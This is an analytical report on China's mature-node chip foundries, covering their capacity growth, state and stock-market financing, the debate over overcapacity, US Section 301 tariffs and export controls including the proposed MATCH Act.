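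**SMIC** is the world's second-largest pure foundry by 2025 sales, according to 文 (2026), in *大赚28.5亿元！中芯国际，最新季度业绩公布*. Its capacity rose from 1,096,500 wpm in the second quarter of 2026 to 1,116,800 in the third, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网, *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%*, 2026). The increase equals 9,000 300mm wafers a month, and at that pace its capacity would grow by about 8% in a year. SMIC is expanding in Beijing, Shenzhen, Shanghai's Lingang area, and Tianjin's Xiqing district, according to Liang.

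If SMIC's 200mm lines can still process 355,000 wafers a month, as they could a year earlier, its 300mm lines can process about 340,000 wafers a month. The 300mm figure includes SMIC's 7nm lines, so not all of it is mature-node capacity.

Phone chips fell from 21.5% of SMIC's wafer revenue to 14.3% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while industrial and automotive chips rose from 11.9% to 19.3%. Some of the new demand is for chips that servers and other AI equipment need besides the AI processor. SMIC's co-chief executive Zhao Haijun named specialty memory, controllers and BCD chips, which combine analog, digital and high-voltage parts to manage power (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). SMIC has been moving capacity from phones and cheaper consumer goods to make these products, according to *中芯国际(688981)2026年三季度业绩点评*, a broker's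 note by 付 and 王 (2026).

**Hua Hong** is growing faster. Its capacity rose 17% in a year, from 543,000 to 636,000 wpm, according to its third-quarter results, 华虹宏力 (2026). Older Hua Hong figures are not comparable with these, because in September 2026 the listed company took over an affiliate, Huali Micro, and restated its past results to include it. Huali Micro shipped roughly 293,000 of the group's 1.9 million wafers in the quarter, so a large part of the jump from older published capacity figures to the new one comes from the change of ownership.

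The listed company now runs three 200mm fabs and one 300mm fab in Shanghai, and two 300mm fabs in nearby Wuxi. It makes microcontrollers, flash memory, power management chips and power switches. Its 40nm low-power process is in stable mass production, according to Li's *China specialty foundry Hua Hong Grace rides 40nm low-power process* (2026). 第一财经's *华虹宏力：坚定看好中国晶圆代工行业和本土半导体产业链的发展前景* (2026) reports that the second Wuxi fab is still ramping up and the third phase is under construction.

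According to TrendForce's *NexChip, Silan and Hua Hong Step Up Efforts in Advancing Mature-Node Foundry* (2026), the wider Hua Hong group has four 300mm lines, one more than the listed company. The extra line probably belongs to HLMC, the group's Huali foundry business. Liang names HLMC, SMIC and Nexchip as drivers of China's 28nm growth.

Hua Hong's utilisation was 102.9%. Utilisation can exceed 100% because a foundry's stated capacity is an estimate that assumes a certain mix of products, and a fab can process more wafers when they need fewer steps.

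**Nexchip** began with display drivers, which still make up 57% of its revenue, and image sensors make up another 27%, according to 晶合集成's *截至2026年9月30日止三个月未经审计业绩公布* (2026). Most of its revenue comes from 90nm, 110nm and 150nm processes. Processes at 55nm and below supplied 16% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 10% a year earlier.

Nexchip's revenue suggests it sold some 135,000 300mm wafers a month, if it earned as much per wafer as Hua Hong did, about $517 per 200mm-equivalent. The true number could easily be higher, because display drivers are cheap. Its next fab, phase four, would add 55,000 wafers a month at 40nm and 28nm, an increase of around 40%. Among the smaller foundries' new projects, this is the most relevant to AI processors, although Nexchip finished developing its 28nm logic process only in March 2026.

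**CanSemi** makes chips at 180nm to 55nm in Guangzhou. Its processes cover display drivers, image sensors, power management and silicon photonics, according to its listing sponsor, 广发证券 (2026). At the end of 2025 it could process 63,300 wafers (300mm) a month in two fabs designed for 80,000. A third fab would bring the total to 120,000, according to *IPO新观察｜粤芯半导体过会，持续亏损下拟募资高达75亿元* (张, 2026).

Many companies besides these four are adding capacity. Silan, an integrated device manufacturer, is planning a 300mm analog line in Xiamen. TrendForce sees a gap in 300mm analog production, since most Chinese 300mm fabs make logic or memory. SEMI counts Sien Integrated among the foundries investing heavily. CR Micro has more 200mm capacity than Hua Hong.

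Smaller builders contribute a great deal to the total. In the third quarter of 2026, SMIC and Hua Hong together added about 63,000 wpm, a pace of roughly 250,000 a year. SEMI expected the whole country to add five times that annual amount in 2025. Some of the difference comes from memory makers, foreign-owned fabs, integrated device manufacturers, and small foundries whose results few people outside China read.

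### From a building to full output

SEMI's *300mm Fab Outlook* tracks a new fab through announcement, construction, equipment move-in and volume production. A company first builds the shell and fits out a cleanroom, where filters keep dust out of the air. After the machines arrive, engineers connect each one to power, gases and very pure water, calibrate it, and run test wafers through the whole process until enough of the chips work. Customers must then approve the new line for their own products. The company has no reason to fill the rest of the floor with machines until they do, so capacity rises in steps over several years.

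Nexchip's phase four will take about two years to go from its first machines to full output, even if everything goes to plan. 每日经济新闻's *晶合集成：公司产能利用率维持高位 四期项目正在进行无尘室装修* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the company was still fitting out the cleanroom and said it would buy equipment in step with its expansion plan. Machines began to arrive in the fourth quarter. Brokers expect the full 55,000 wafers a month in 2028, according to 中财网's *晶合集成Q3营收新高 毛利率跃升+四期扩产落地* (2026). Counting those wafers as part of China's capacity in early 2026 would have been at least two years too early.

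Delays can arise at any of these stages. A machine may arrive late, the process may yield too few working chips, or customers may be slow to switch. Even a line that works well can stand half empty while customers prepare their designs for it.

Some announced capacity is never installed because the machines cost far more than the building and companies usually order them in batches. If prices fall or money runs short after the first batch, a company can leave the remaining floor empty without cancelling the project. CanSemi's 80,000 is this kind of figure. Its two fabs had reached 79% of it by the end of 2025, and part of the money from the company's stock listing is meant for the third phase, which is included in the 80,000. The 40,000 planned for the third fab is additional and further from production.

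Announced figures are best read as the capacity a fab's building could hold once fully equipped. The installed capacity reported in company results is much better evidence of how many wafers the fab could process today.

### Who pays

Most of the spending on a fab comes before it earns any revenue. Its owner spreads the price of the machines over several years as depreciation, and the charge is the same whether they run or sit idle. 凤凰网 calculates that depreciation and amortisation made up 42% of SMIC's cost of sales in the third quarter of 2026, even with the company running at 97% of capacity. A fab that is still filling up has to spread the same charge over far fewer wafers.

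Private investors would not carry that burden for long, so much of the money comes from the state. The central government invests mainly through the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, which it set up in 2014. A third round, launched in 2024, has registered capital of 344 billion yuan, about $50 billion at late-2026 exchange rates. The fund buys shares in chip companies, often in the subsidiary that owns a particular fab, and the fab's host city often invests too.

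This arrangement lets a foundry build more than it could afford alone, but it has to share the profits. Outside shareholders in SMIC's subsidiaries had a claim on $223 million, or 34%, of SMIC's $651 million profit in the third quarter. At Hua Hong, outside shareholders held $4.4 billion of the group's $11.3 billion in equity.

Hefei, an inland city west of Shanghai, is the clearest case of a local government doing the same. In November 2026 Nexchip announced a capital increase of 9.1 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) for the subsidiary responsible for phase four. The investors are Nexchip itself, Hefei's state investment company and a firm tied to the electronics manufacturer Huaqin (郭, 2026, *晶合集成四期增资91亿 合肥国资与华勤技术押注*). The investment gives Hefei a chip industry, and Huaqin may be hoping it will secure a supply of chips.

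The rest of the money comes from stock markets. Nexchip, already listed in Shanghai, raised about HK$7.3 billion in Hong Kong in 2026 and set aside more than half for research on a 22nm process. Hua Hong is also listed in both cities. It spent $601 million on plant and equipment in the third quarter, 95% of it on 300mm lines, and ended the quarter with $6 billion in cash. Government subsidies contributed only $12 million to its income. A mature-node foundry with full fabs can evidently fund a good part of its own growth.

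CanSemi cannot. Its sales rose from 1.04 billion yuan in 2023 to 2.58 billion in 2025, but its losses rose too:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (billion yuan) | 1.04 | 1.68 | 2.58 |
| Net loss to shareholders (billion yuan) | 1.92 | 2.25 | 2.35 |
| Gross margin | −115% | −71% | −58% |
| Subsidies counted as income (billion yuan) | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.41 |

CanSemi's gross margin of −58% means it spent 1.58 yuan to make each yuan's worth of wafers, before paying for research or interest. Wang (2026) points out in *CanSemi IPO exposes strains in China's mature-node chip push* that higher utilisation has helped but has not closed the gap between costs and revenue. The company lost more than 10 billion yuan in the eight years to the end of 2025.

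Old technology alone doesn't explain this, since Nexchip had a gross margin of 25% while selling mostly at 90nm and above. CanSemi's fabs are newer and earn less. Its 2025 sales come to about 3,400 yuan per 300mm wafer of year-end capacity, whereas Hua Hong took in roughly 8,000 yuan per wafer in the third quarter of 2026. This comparison overstates the gap, because CanSemi's average capacity in 2025 was below its year-end level and prices rose in 2026, but correcting for both would still leave a large gap.

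In June 2026 the Shenzhen stock exchange approved CanSemi's plan to raise 7.5 billion yuan by selling shares on ChiNext, the exchange's board for young companies. CanSemi was the first unprofitable company to be approved since the exchange reformed ChiNext's rules that April. The company plans to spend much of the money, which is a little over three times its 2025 loss, on equipment and research.

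CanSemi expects its first profit in 2029 at the earliest, and that forecast includes subsidies. If sales, margins or subsidies fall short, the date could slip to 2031 or later, according to 中财网's *广州第一芯”迎IPO大考 盈利还得等两三年* (2026). Its third fab will also add depreciation. CanSemi therefore depends on its backers to keep building, and Guangdong's semiconductor fund, which owns 11% of the company, has reasons other than profit to support it.

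### How good were past forecasts?

In March 2023, SEMI (2023) forecast that China's 300mm capacity would reach 2.4 million wafers a month in 2026, or 25% of a world total of 9.6 million. That world total closely matches SEMI's June 2025 projection of 11.1 million for 2028 with growth of 7% a year, which implies 9.7 million for 2026.

The forecast for China was much too low. SEMI's later figure of 10.1 million wpm for 2025 covers wafers of all sizes, counted in 200mm equivalents, and 2.4 million 300mm wafers would make up only 5.4 million of it. The other 4.7 million would have to come from 200mm and smaller lines. That equals well over half of the world's 200mm capacity, yet SMIC, CR Micro and Hua Hong together have only about a tenth. If China instead has a third of the world's 200mm capacity, about the same as its share of all mature capacity, its 300mm lines could process around 3.3 million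 wafers a month in 2025, or a little over 3 million after allowing for 150mm fabs. China would then have passed the 2026 forecast a year early, with about a third of the world's 300mm capacity instead of a quarter.

The forecast for the world total was right, so fabs outside China must have fallen short of the forecast by about as much as China exceeded it. In 2023, SEMI correctly expected export controls to push Chinese state investment towards mature nodes, but it underestimated how much would follow.

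TrendForce also underestimated China's share. In October 2023 it forecast 33% for 2027, but its own figure for production in 2024 was already higher. A change of method may explain part of the difference.

National forecasts were too low even though individual fabs often fall behind schedule, most likely because forecasters add up the projects they know about and new ones keep appearing in China. Forecasts are therefore more likely to give too early a date for a single Chinese fab and too low a total for the whole country.

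## Is China building more than the market needs?

In late 2026 China was not building more mature-node capacity than its customers could use. SMIC ran at 97% of capacity in the third quarter, Hua Hong ran at over 100%, and both earned more per wafer than a year earlier. Because very few of their lines stand idle, a government that redirected lines to AI processors would take most of the wafers from cars, appliances and server parts. Two years earlier there were signs that China was building too much, and the United States opened a trade case that is still under way.

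### What counts as overcapacity

A fab may be half-empty because it is new or because its customers are in a slump. Rhodium Group treats temporary underuse as a harmless part of the business cycle and calls underuse a problem only when government intervention sustains it. In chipmaking, overcapacity means that fabs persistently run well below the roughly 80% utilization that Rhodium Group gives as the industry's ideal.

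The 80% is a rule of thumb. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which investigates foreign trade practices, also used it in March 2026 as the healthy rate for many industries. Its notice in the Federal Register (2026) takes the figure from a presidential proclamation on steel. *What the Heck Is “Structural Excess Capacity”?* (2026), a post on the economics blog Econbrowser, finds that odd. The figure does fit chips, though. According to CSIS, some in the industry want supply to exceed demand by 15–20%, which means utilisation of roughly 83–87%.

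Utilisation can also mislead, so any test of overcapacity needs to consider prices and profits too. A foundry whose backers tolerate losses can fill its fabs by selling wafers below cost. The surplus then shows up as losses at that foundry or unused capacity at its rivals. CanSemi spent far more on making its wafers in 2025 than it earned from them, and it would still put pressure on competitors if every machine were running.

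### The case for a surplus

China has announced more than $150 billion in state funding for its chip industry, and much of the support comes in forms other than grants. The US chipmakers' association, SIA (2025), lists share purchases by ministries and state-owned companies, cheap loans from state banks, tax breaks, reduced utility rates and free or discounted land. It complains that government funds keep firms going even when they show no sign of becoming viable. If that is right, the risk of running out of money, which usually keeps firms from building too much, does little to stop them in China.

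Spending patterns fit this account. Rhodium Group's comparison shows that Chinese foundries spent far more on plant and equipment, relative to their sales, than foreign competitors did between 2015 and 2022. A high ratio means a company is building for sales it does not yet have. But any young foundry will have a high ratio, as Rhodium Group acknowledges, and Nexchip was a young foundry for much of the period.

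Then prices fell. In late 2023, SMIC, Hua Hong and Nexchip reportedly won customers from GlobalFoundries, Samsung and Taiwan's PSMC by offering lower prices, and their foreign rivals responded with cuts of 10% to 30%. Some Taiwanese firms were reportedly leaving certain product lines. These reports come from the trade press because foundries negotiate prices privately and rarely publish them.

Hutcheson, of the research firm TechInsights, makes the boldest claim, estimating in *China's IC Market Flooding* that China's capacity could cover almost 100% of demand for mature chips. He puts world utilisation at these nodes well below 80% and describes a glut inside China, with collapsing prices and bankruptcies.

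The "almost 100%" estimate makes sense only for demand within China. China has at most about 38% of the world's mature capacity, so even if the world used only three quarters of its capacity, Chinese fabs could meet only about half of world demand. Even for demand within China, the estimate is higher than others. An unpublished industry study cited by CSIS put the figure at 37% in 2020 and about 90% by 2030, if China completes every announced fab. A separate CSIS review, *China's Mature Semiconductor Overcapacity*, quotes a May 2024 Bernstein Research estimate that China would need about four more years of spending at the 2023 rate to meet its own needs in mature logic.

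Hutcheson reports that average chip prices fell by more than 10% in China in 2024 but rose by more than 50% elsewhere. A rise that large almost certainly reflects AI processors and memory, which the rest of the world buys in greater quantity, so the gap between the two averages is weak evidence about mature chips. The fall within China is better evidence of a glut.

Many who worried about a surplus feared a future one. The historian Chris Miller told Congress in 2024 that China accounted for a third of the wafer capacity under construction worldwide, and that this threatened Western firms' profits. Rhodium Group called the utilisation data from that time "inconclusive" because the rates at SMIC, Hua Hong and Nexchip were all moving towards the global average.

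### Paul Triolo's case against it

Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy Albright Stonebridge Group, made the best-known reply in a 2024 essay for CSIS. He argues that mature chips differ in several ways from solar panels, which Chinese factories aimed at export markets from the start, driving down prices worldwide.

Mature-node chips have no single market. Fabs at the same node are seldom interchangeable, so a total for all capacity at 40nm or 90nm cannot show whether any particular product is in surplus. A country can have a glut of display drivers and a shortage of car chips at the same time. Rhodium Group expects oversupply to do the most harm in analog, power and discrete chips, because customers can switch suppliers fairly easily. Microcontrollers are harder to replace because each runs its maker's own software, and switching means reworking the product around it.

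Triolo also argues that foundries, which hold most of China's mature capacity, make only what customers have ordered, often under long contracts. They therefore have little reason to pile up unsold chips. But these contracts do much less to prevent overcapacity, because a foundry decides how much to build years before most of the orders arrive. If the orders don't arrive, it has idle machines and a motive to cut prices.

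Triolo's third argument is that the Chinese market would split off from the rest of the world and absorb the new wafers, so they would not flood export markets. China still imported a large majority of the chips it used, and its foundries were turning to local customers. The domestic share of SMIC's customers had risen from 40% to nearly 80% in five years.

This may not reassure foreign suppliers, because every chip that a Chinese fab makes for a Chinese customer in place of an imported one frees capacity in Texas, Dresden or Hsinchu. Some of the switch is also political. Triolo notes that state-owned companies have orders to move to domestic technology suppliers by 2027, and he concedes that others can fairly call the policy protectionist.

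He also disputes that subsidies explain the low prices. Foundries everywhere cut prices in the post-pandemic slump, and SMIC's and Hua Hong's margins and depreciation were close to industry averages. He attributes much of the price difference to better cost control. This fits poorly with Rhodium Group's spending ratios, although a company can earn ordinary margins on its existing fabs while spending unusually large sums on new ones.

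### What happened in 2025 and 2026

The two sides at least implicitly predicted different outcomes. If the surplus was structural, the new fabs should have been underused and prices should have stayed low after the slump ended, whereas if Triolo was right, orders should have grown along with capacity.

| | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC utilisation | 95.8% | 93.7% | 97.3% |
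| Hua Hong utilisation | 108.7% | 104.1% | 102.9% |
| SMIC gross margin | 22.0% | 25.3% | 29.9% |
| Hua Hong gross margin | 17.0% | 19.9% | 24.6% |

SMIC shipped 3.03 million 200mm-equivalent wafers in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.50 million a year earlier, according to 文. 凤凰网 calculates that its revenue per wafer rose about 11% over the same period, to around $1,008. Part of that increase came from a shift to more expensive products, so the price of a given chip rose by less.

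Hua Hong's revenue grew by 19.9% and its shipments by 11.5%, so its revenue per wafer rose by about 7.6%. In its results, the company describes supply as tight in some product lines even as it adds capacity. Its utilisation fell by almost six percentage points because it added capacity faster than orders grew, but remained far above 80%.

Nexchip, the newest of the three, said in September 2026 that its utilisation was still high. It had once won orders by undercutting its rivals, but was now taking the display-driver and image-sensor orders that Taiwanese foundries no longer wanted.

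Much of the demand comes from AI servers, whose power chips had pushed 200mm utilisation at the ten largest foundries to nearly 90%. Foundries have raised prices, and TrendForce expects utilisation of 200mm lines to stay above 80%. It found less strain on 300mm mature lines, which include 28nm, and no severe shortage there.

In the DIGITIMES column *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, Hsiao (2026) concludes that Chinese foundries have shown they can run at full capacity, raise prices and make money at mature nodes, largely because Chinese customers buy their wafers. SMIC's sales bear out both this conclusion and Triolo's prediction of where the wafers would go. Ma reports that China accounted for 90.8% of SMIC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and the United States for 7.8%.

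However, his case is unproven for China as a whole. SMIC and Hua Hong are China's strongest mature-node foundries, but they account for only about a fifth of the capacity the country adds each year. SMIC's figures also include its 7nm lines. CanSemi's losses grew through 2025, and small foundries that report little could be doing worse.

Demand varies by product even at SMIC. According to 付 and 王, its managers expect stable or rising prices for car, industrial and AI-support chips in 2027, but see no basis for raising prices on phone chips and cheaper consumer products. Phones and consumer electronics bring in 55% of SMIC's wafer revenue, although demand is not weak for all consumer products.

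The shortage may also end. SMIC's Zhao Haijun told reporters that the industry expects a severe capacity crunch in 2027, lasting until the middle or second half of 2028. Zhao is negotiating price rises, which gives him a strong incentive to forecast scarcity, and his forecast covers memory and AI processors as well as mature chips. Under this forecast, the crunch would ease in the same year that brokers expect Nexchip's next fab to reach full output. If AI spending slowed at about that time, the surplus that people feared in 2024 could arrive then.

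For now, SMIC has little spare capacity to redirect. The unused 2.7% is about 13,000 300mm wafers a month, spread over all its nodes and sites, and some of it is probably downtime for repairs. At 80% utilisation, the unused capacity would have been nearly 100,000 wafers a month. An AI programme that needed more than a few thousand wafers a month from SMIC would have to displace paying customers. The first orders displaced would presumably be for phone and cheap consumer chips, which SMIC is already cutting back.

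### The US survey and the tariff

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department began surveying companies about their use of Chinese chips. The 97 chip users that replied had combined annual revenue of nearly $3 trillion, and their products contained an estimated $111 billion worth of chips. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security estimates that Chinese-owned foundries made only 2.8% of those chips by number and 1.3% by value, even though about two thirds of the companies' products probably contained at least one. American or European companies had designed almost all of the chips from Chinese-owned foundries and hired the foundries to make them.

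These estimates are uncertain because 44% of the companies could not tell whether their products contained such chips. Three large companies accounted for 80% of the estimated use. Still, respondents who knew their supply chains well reported shares about as low as those who did not, which suggests that the true share is not much higher.

The bureau also questioned 22 chip suppliers. Where they could compare prices, 72% of wafers were cheaper at the Chinese foundry, with a median difference of 10%. Several suppliers complained of price pressure, and one warned of overcapacity in some products in the second half of the decade. But for 31% of the chips that Chinese foundries made for them, the suppliers knew of no other foundry that could make them. A 10% discount is too small to show whether subsidies or lower costs explain it. The survey is better evidence of dependence on Chinese foundries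 than of a glut, and that dependence was widespread but shallow.

USTR opened its own investigation of Chinese mature chips in December 2024 under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs against unfair foreign practices. China declined to hold consultations. A year later, USTR's *Notice of Action* (2025) found that China was targeting the chip industry "for dominance". It cites more than 100 government plans over 25 years, with targets that include 80% of domestic sales and 56% of international sales. USTR argues that setting a target for market share means aiming to displace other producers. The notice gives no figures for utilisation or prices, so evidence that fabs are running at full capacity does not refute its finding.

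Kilcrease, of the Washington think tank CNAS, made that distinction in testimony to USTR in 2026. She accepted that China's utilisation in these chips matched industry standards, but argued that its growing share was still a strategic problem because American buyers could lose other trusted suppliers. This complaint is more durable than overcapacity because it would still hold if order books stayed full for several more years.

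USTR then set an initial tariff of 0% and said it would raise it on 23 June 2027, to a rate it must announce at least 30 days earlier. The increase would come on top of an existing 50% tariff on Chinese chips. Transport Topics' *US Holds Off on New Chinese Chip Tariffs Amid Trump-Xi Truce* links the delay to the trade truce that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached in October 2025, and presents the pending increase as leverage if the truce fails. According to *USTR Schedules Additional Section 301 Tariffs on Chinese Semiconductors* (2025), a note by the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent, the decision leaves open whether USTR will impose any extra tariff.

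Even a high tariff rate might do little, because the tariff covers 18 product codes for chips, their parts and silicon, but not the cars, phones and appliances in which most Chinese chips reach the United States. Direct US imports of Chinese chips were worth only $2.09 billion in 2024, down from $3.88 billion in 2018, according to Caixin's *U.S. to Hit Chinese Chips With New Tariffs in 2027* (2025). The Congressional Research Service lists extending tariffs to the chips inside other goods as an option for Congress, but customs officers would then need to know which goods contain Chinese chips, and many manufacturers could not tell the Commerce Department this about their own products. From December 2027, a separate law will bar federal agencies from buying products that contain chips from certain Chinese firms.

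China's foreign ministry responded the day after the announcement, and Caixin reports that Beijing opposes the tariff as destabilising. In July 2026 the commerce ministry described a wider US investigation into manufacturing overcapacity as unilateralism, according to Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry slams US Section 301 probe targeting overcapacity as unilateralism* (2026).

That wider investigation has since produced a tariff proposal. On 25 November 2026, USTR (2026) found that 14 economies, including China, had "structural excess capacity" in manufacturing. Most Chinese goods would face a duty of up to 20%, with lower rates or exemptions for goods on two lists, according to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026). The 20% includes a 12.5% duty already in force over forced labour, so the proposal would add about 7.5 percentage points. Older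 tariffs would remain, bringing the total for certain products above 40%, according to China Money Network's *U.S. Proposes New Tariffs on China and 13 Other Trade Partners* (2026).

The proposal does not single out chips, and nothing has taken effect. Requests to speak at the hearings are due by 5 January 2027. Gundermann (2026), in *USTR's Overcapacity Findings*, argues that the tariffs would set back US efforts against excess capacity. They could do so in mature chips because most of the alternative suppliers are in Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the European Union, which would also face duties of up to 15%.

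## What do export controls leave China free to build?

In early December 2026, a Chinese fab that made nothing finer than 28nm could still buy nearly all the foreign equipment it needed, including immersion lithography machines that can also make much finer chips. The US Congress was close to passing a bill, the MATCH Act, that would cut off new immersion machines to every fab in China except existing foreign-owned ones. Most Chinese companies could still add capacity at 55nm and above, but growth at 28nm and 40nm would depend on machines already in the country, because Chinese toolmakers do not yet produce immersion machines in volume.

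### Where the line falls

The United States drew the present line in October 2022. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) gave the purpose as holding back China's military modernisation while interfering with commercial trade "no more than necessary". The controls apply to the production of "advanced-node" chips:

- Logic chips are advanced at 16/14nm and below. They are also advanced at any node if their transistors are not planar, which rules out FinFETs sold under a coarser label.
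- NAND flash is advanced from 128 layers up.
- DRAM was originally advanced at a half-pitch of 18nm or less. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) changed this definition in December 2024, to one based on the size of the memory cells and how densely they are packed.

The export controls' original memory limits match the eCFR's limits for "legacy" chips under the CHIPS Act, but the logic limits leave a gap between legacy and advanced. Planar processes at 22nm or 20nm fall into that gap. If Nexchip's planned 22nm process is planar, the company could equip it about as freely as a 28nm line.

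Under President Biden, the Bureau of Industry and Security updated its chip controls every year. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, it has made no substantive change since December 2024. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) mainly concerns the checks that foundries and packaging companies make on their customers. The Congressional Research Service notes that the US government has allowed most trade with China below the thresholds.

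### What a 28nm fab can still buy

US rules can block a machine because of what it is, what the buyer will make with it, or who the buyer is.

The bureau sorts the tools it controls into classes. The strictest class for chipmaking equipment is 3B001, and a tool in it needs a licence for any destination in China, even a fab that makes only washing-machine controllers. In December 2024 the bureau moved some tools from 3B001 to a new class, 3B993, according to the law firm Blank Rome (2024). Another new class, 3B994, covers tools that can support advanced production but do not warrant such strict treatment.

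The end-use rule covers a much wider range of equipment, including spare parts. It applies to any item under US jurisdiction that the exporter knows is going to a fab that makes advanced-node chips. It does not apply to a fab that makes only planar 28nm chips.

The US restricts named companies mainly through the Entity List, which covers foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. SMIC has been on it since 2020, so for its 28nm lines it needs licences for American machines and parts that an unlisted competitor could order without one, though US policy has been to consider such requests for mature nodes case by case.

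The Netherlands and Japan, which make much of the chipmaking equipment, also restrict exports. ASML, a Dutch company, dominates lithography, and Japan's Tokyo Electron makes etching, deposition and coating machines. The Netherlands bars ASML from selling extreme-ultraviolet machines to China and requires licences for certain immersion machines, according to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review*. Japan has controlled exports of 23 categories of advanced equipment since July 2023.

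| Control | Can a 28nm fab in China buy new tools? | Can it get parts and servicing? |
|---|---|---|
| US tool list | Yes, but the strictest class needs a licence | Yes, for most tools |
| US end-use rule | Yes, if the fab makes nothing advanced | Yes, on the same condition |
| US Entity List | Only with a licence | Only with a licence for American parts and services |
| Dutch licensing | Yes, but some immersion machines need a licence | Yes |
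| Japanese licensing | Yes, but 23 categories need a licence | Yes |

The three countries differ most on servicing. ChinaTalk reports that the American toolmakers KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials may not service machines in China's advanced fabs, while ASML and Tokyo Electron still do. The Netherlands and Japan allow this even for machines that their companies could no longer sell to the same customer. 28nm fabs face even less risk of losing service.

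### How does an exporter know what a fab makes?

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* (2025) requires a licence only if the exporter has "knowledge" of the forbidden use when it ships the item. US export law counts awareness of a high probability of that use as knowledge, so a company cannot protect itself by declining to ask. The bureau also publishes "red flags" that an exporter must look into. An order for a more precise machine than the customer's products require would be an obvious red flag.

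Even a careful exporter, though, sees little more than the order, the customer's explanation and perhaps the inside of the building on installation day. Many fabs run several processes side by side, and commercial databases disagree about which nodes even Samsung offers, although Samsung has no reason to hide them. If a Chinese fab wanted to hide its nodes, they could be much harder to identify.

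A company may also buy equipment genuinely intending to make 28nm chips, then move to finer chips three years later, when what the exporter knew at shipment no longer matters. Much of the equipment would still be useful, since the Congressional Research Service cites several experts who put the overlap in technology between one node and the next at up to 80%.

Immersion lithography is the clearest example of this overlap. A 28nm fab can print most layers with a single exposure, while a 7nm fab needs several almost perfectly aligned exposures for its finest layers. Regulators therefore sort immersion machines by overlay, the error in aligning one pattern with another. US rules put machines with an overlay of 1.5nm or less in category 3B001, and those between 1.5nm and 2.4nm in 3B993.

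Although this ranks the machines sensibly, it is a poor way to separate mature production from advanced, because the less precise machines can make 7nm chips too. To ensure that no machine was ever used on a 7nm line, regulators would have to deny immersion machines to 28nm fabs as well.

### The MATCH Act

As introduced in April 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act (*MATCH Act*, 2026) would ban exports of "chokepoint" equipment to all of China. These are tools that no Chinese company makes in high volume and to a standard comparable with the market leader's. The bill names some outright, including every immersion lithography machine "regardless of overlay". Senator Kim's office describes the ban as covering tools for "advanced and legacy chips", so the bill is meant to affect mature fabs too.

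The bill also lists companies whose plants would lose access to almost all foreign equipment, whatever those plants make. It covers any item that contains controlled American content or chips designed or made using American technology, so few modern machines would be exempt.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill on 22 April, The Next Web reports. An early amendment removed a blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools, which cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. In June, Baumgartner (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a milder version for the annual defence bill:

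| | April bill | June amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for chokepoint tools | Denied | Presumed denied |
| Servicing of those tools | Denied | Needs a licence |
| Companies covered at every node | SMIC, Hua Hong, Huawei, memory makers CXMT and YMTC, Chinese toolmakers | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Chinese toolmakers |
| Time for allies to adopt similar rules | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |

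Both versions cover immersion machines regardless of their overlay. The amendment does this by adopting 3B993's description of the machines and striking out one parameter, which appears to be the overlay limit. Both versions also exempt existing foreign-owned fabs in China, so TSMC's plants there could keep buying equipment, but a new foreign-owned fab could not get chokepoint tools.

Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, gains most from the June wording. It would still lose access to immersion lithography machines, which it needs for its 40nm process, but it could keep buying other foreign tools for its coarser lines. SMIC could lose access to those other tools too, even for a line that makes 180nm power chips.

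The White House opposed the bill in August, Semafor reported. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed it and two related bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott's approval was the last needed to add them to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In the version Faisal describes, allies would have 150 days, and companies such as ASML would need US permission to service restricted tools in China. Congress had not yet released the final text, so the list of covered companies could still change.

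If the president signed the bill in late December, the 150 days would run out in late May 2027. That would leave time to stockpile, a risk acknowledged in both versions. Nexchip, which has only begun to equip its 40nm and 28nm fab, would have good reason to order all its immersion machines now.

### The arguments

Supporters want controls on the whole country because Chinese companies can evade controls on particular buyers. Senator Ricketts's office (2026) argues that they do so through front companies and subsidiaries. A countrywide ban removes the need to find out who is behind an order or what a fab makes. This is a strong argument for the immersion provisions, but it means accepting that a policy aimed at advanced fabs will also restrict mature ones.

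They also complain that American toolmakers lose business to foreign competitors under the present rules. Servicing can bring in up to 25% of a toolmaker's income, according to ChinaTalk, and companies bound by the strictest national rules get none of that income from China's advanced fabs. The June amendment addresses this complaint by stating that it does not direct officials to impose controls that allies do not match.

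China supplied nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, and the company expects that share to fall to about 20% in 2026. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), citing the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad, reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that a ban would only make Chinese rivals develop their own machines faster.

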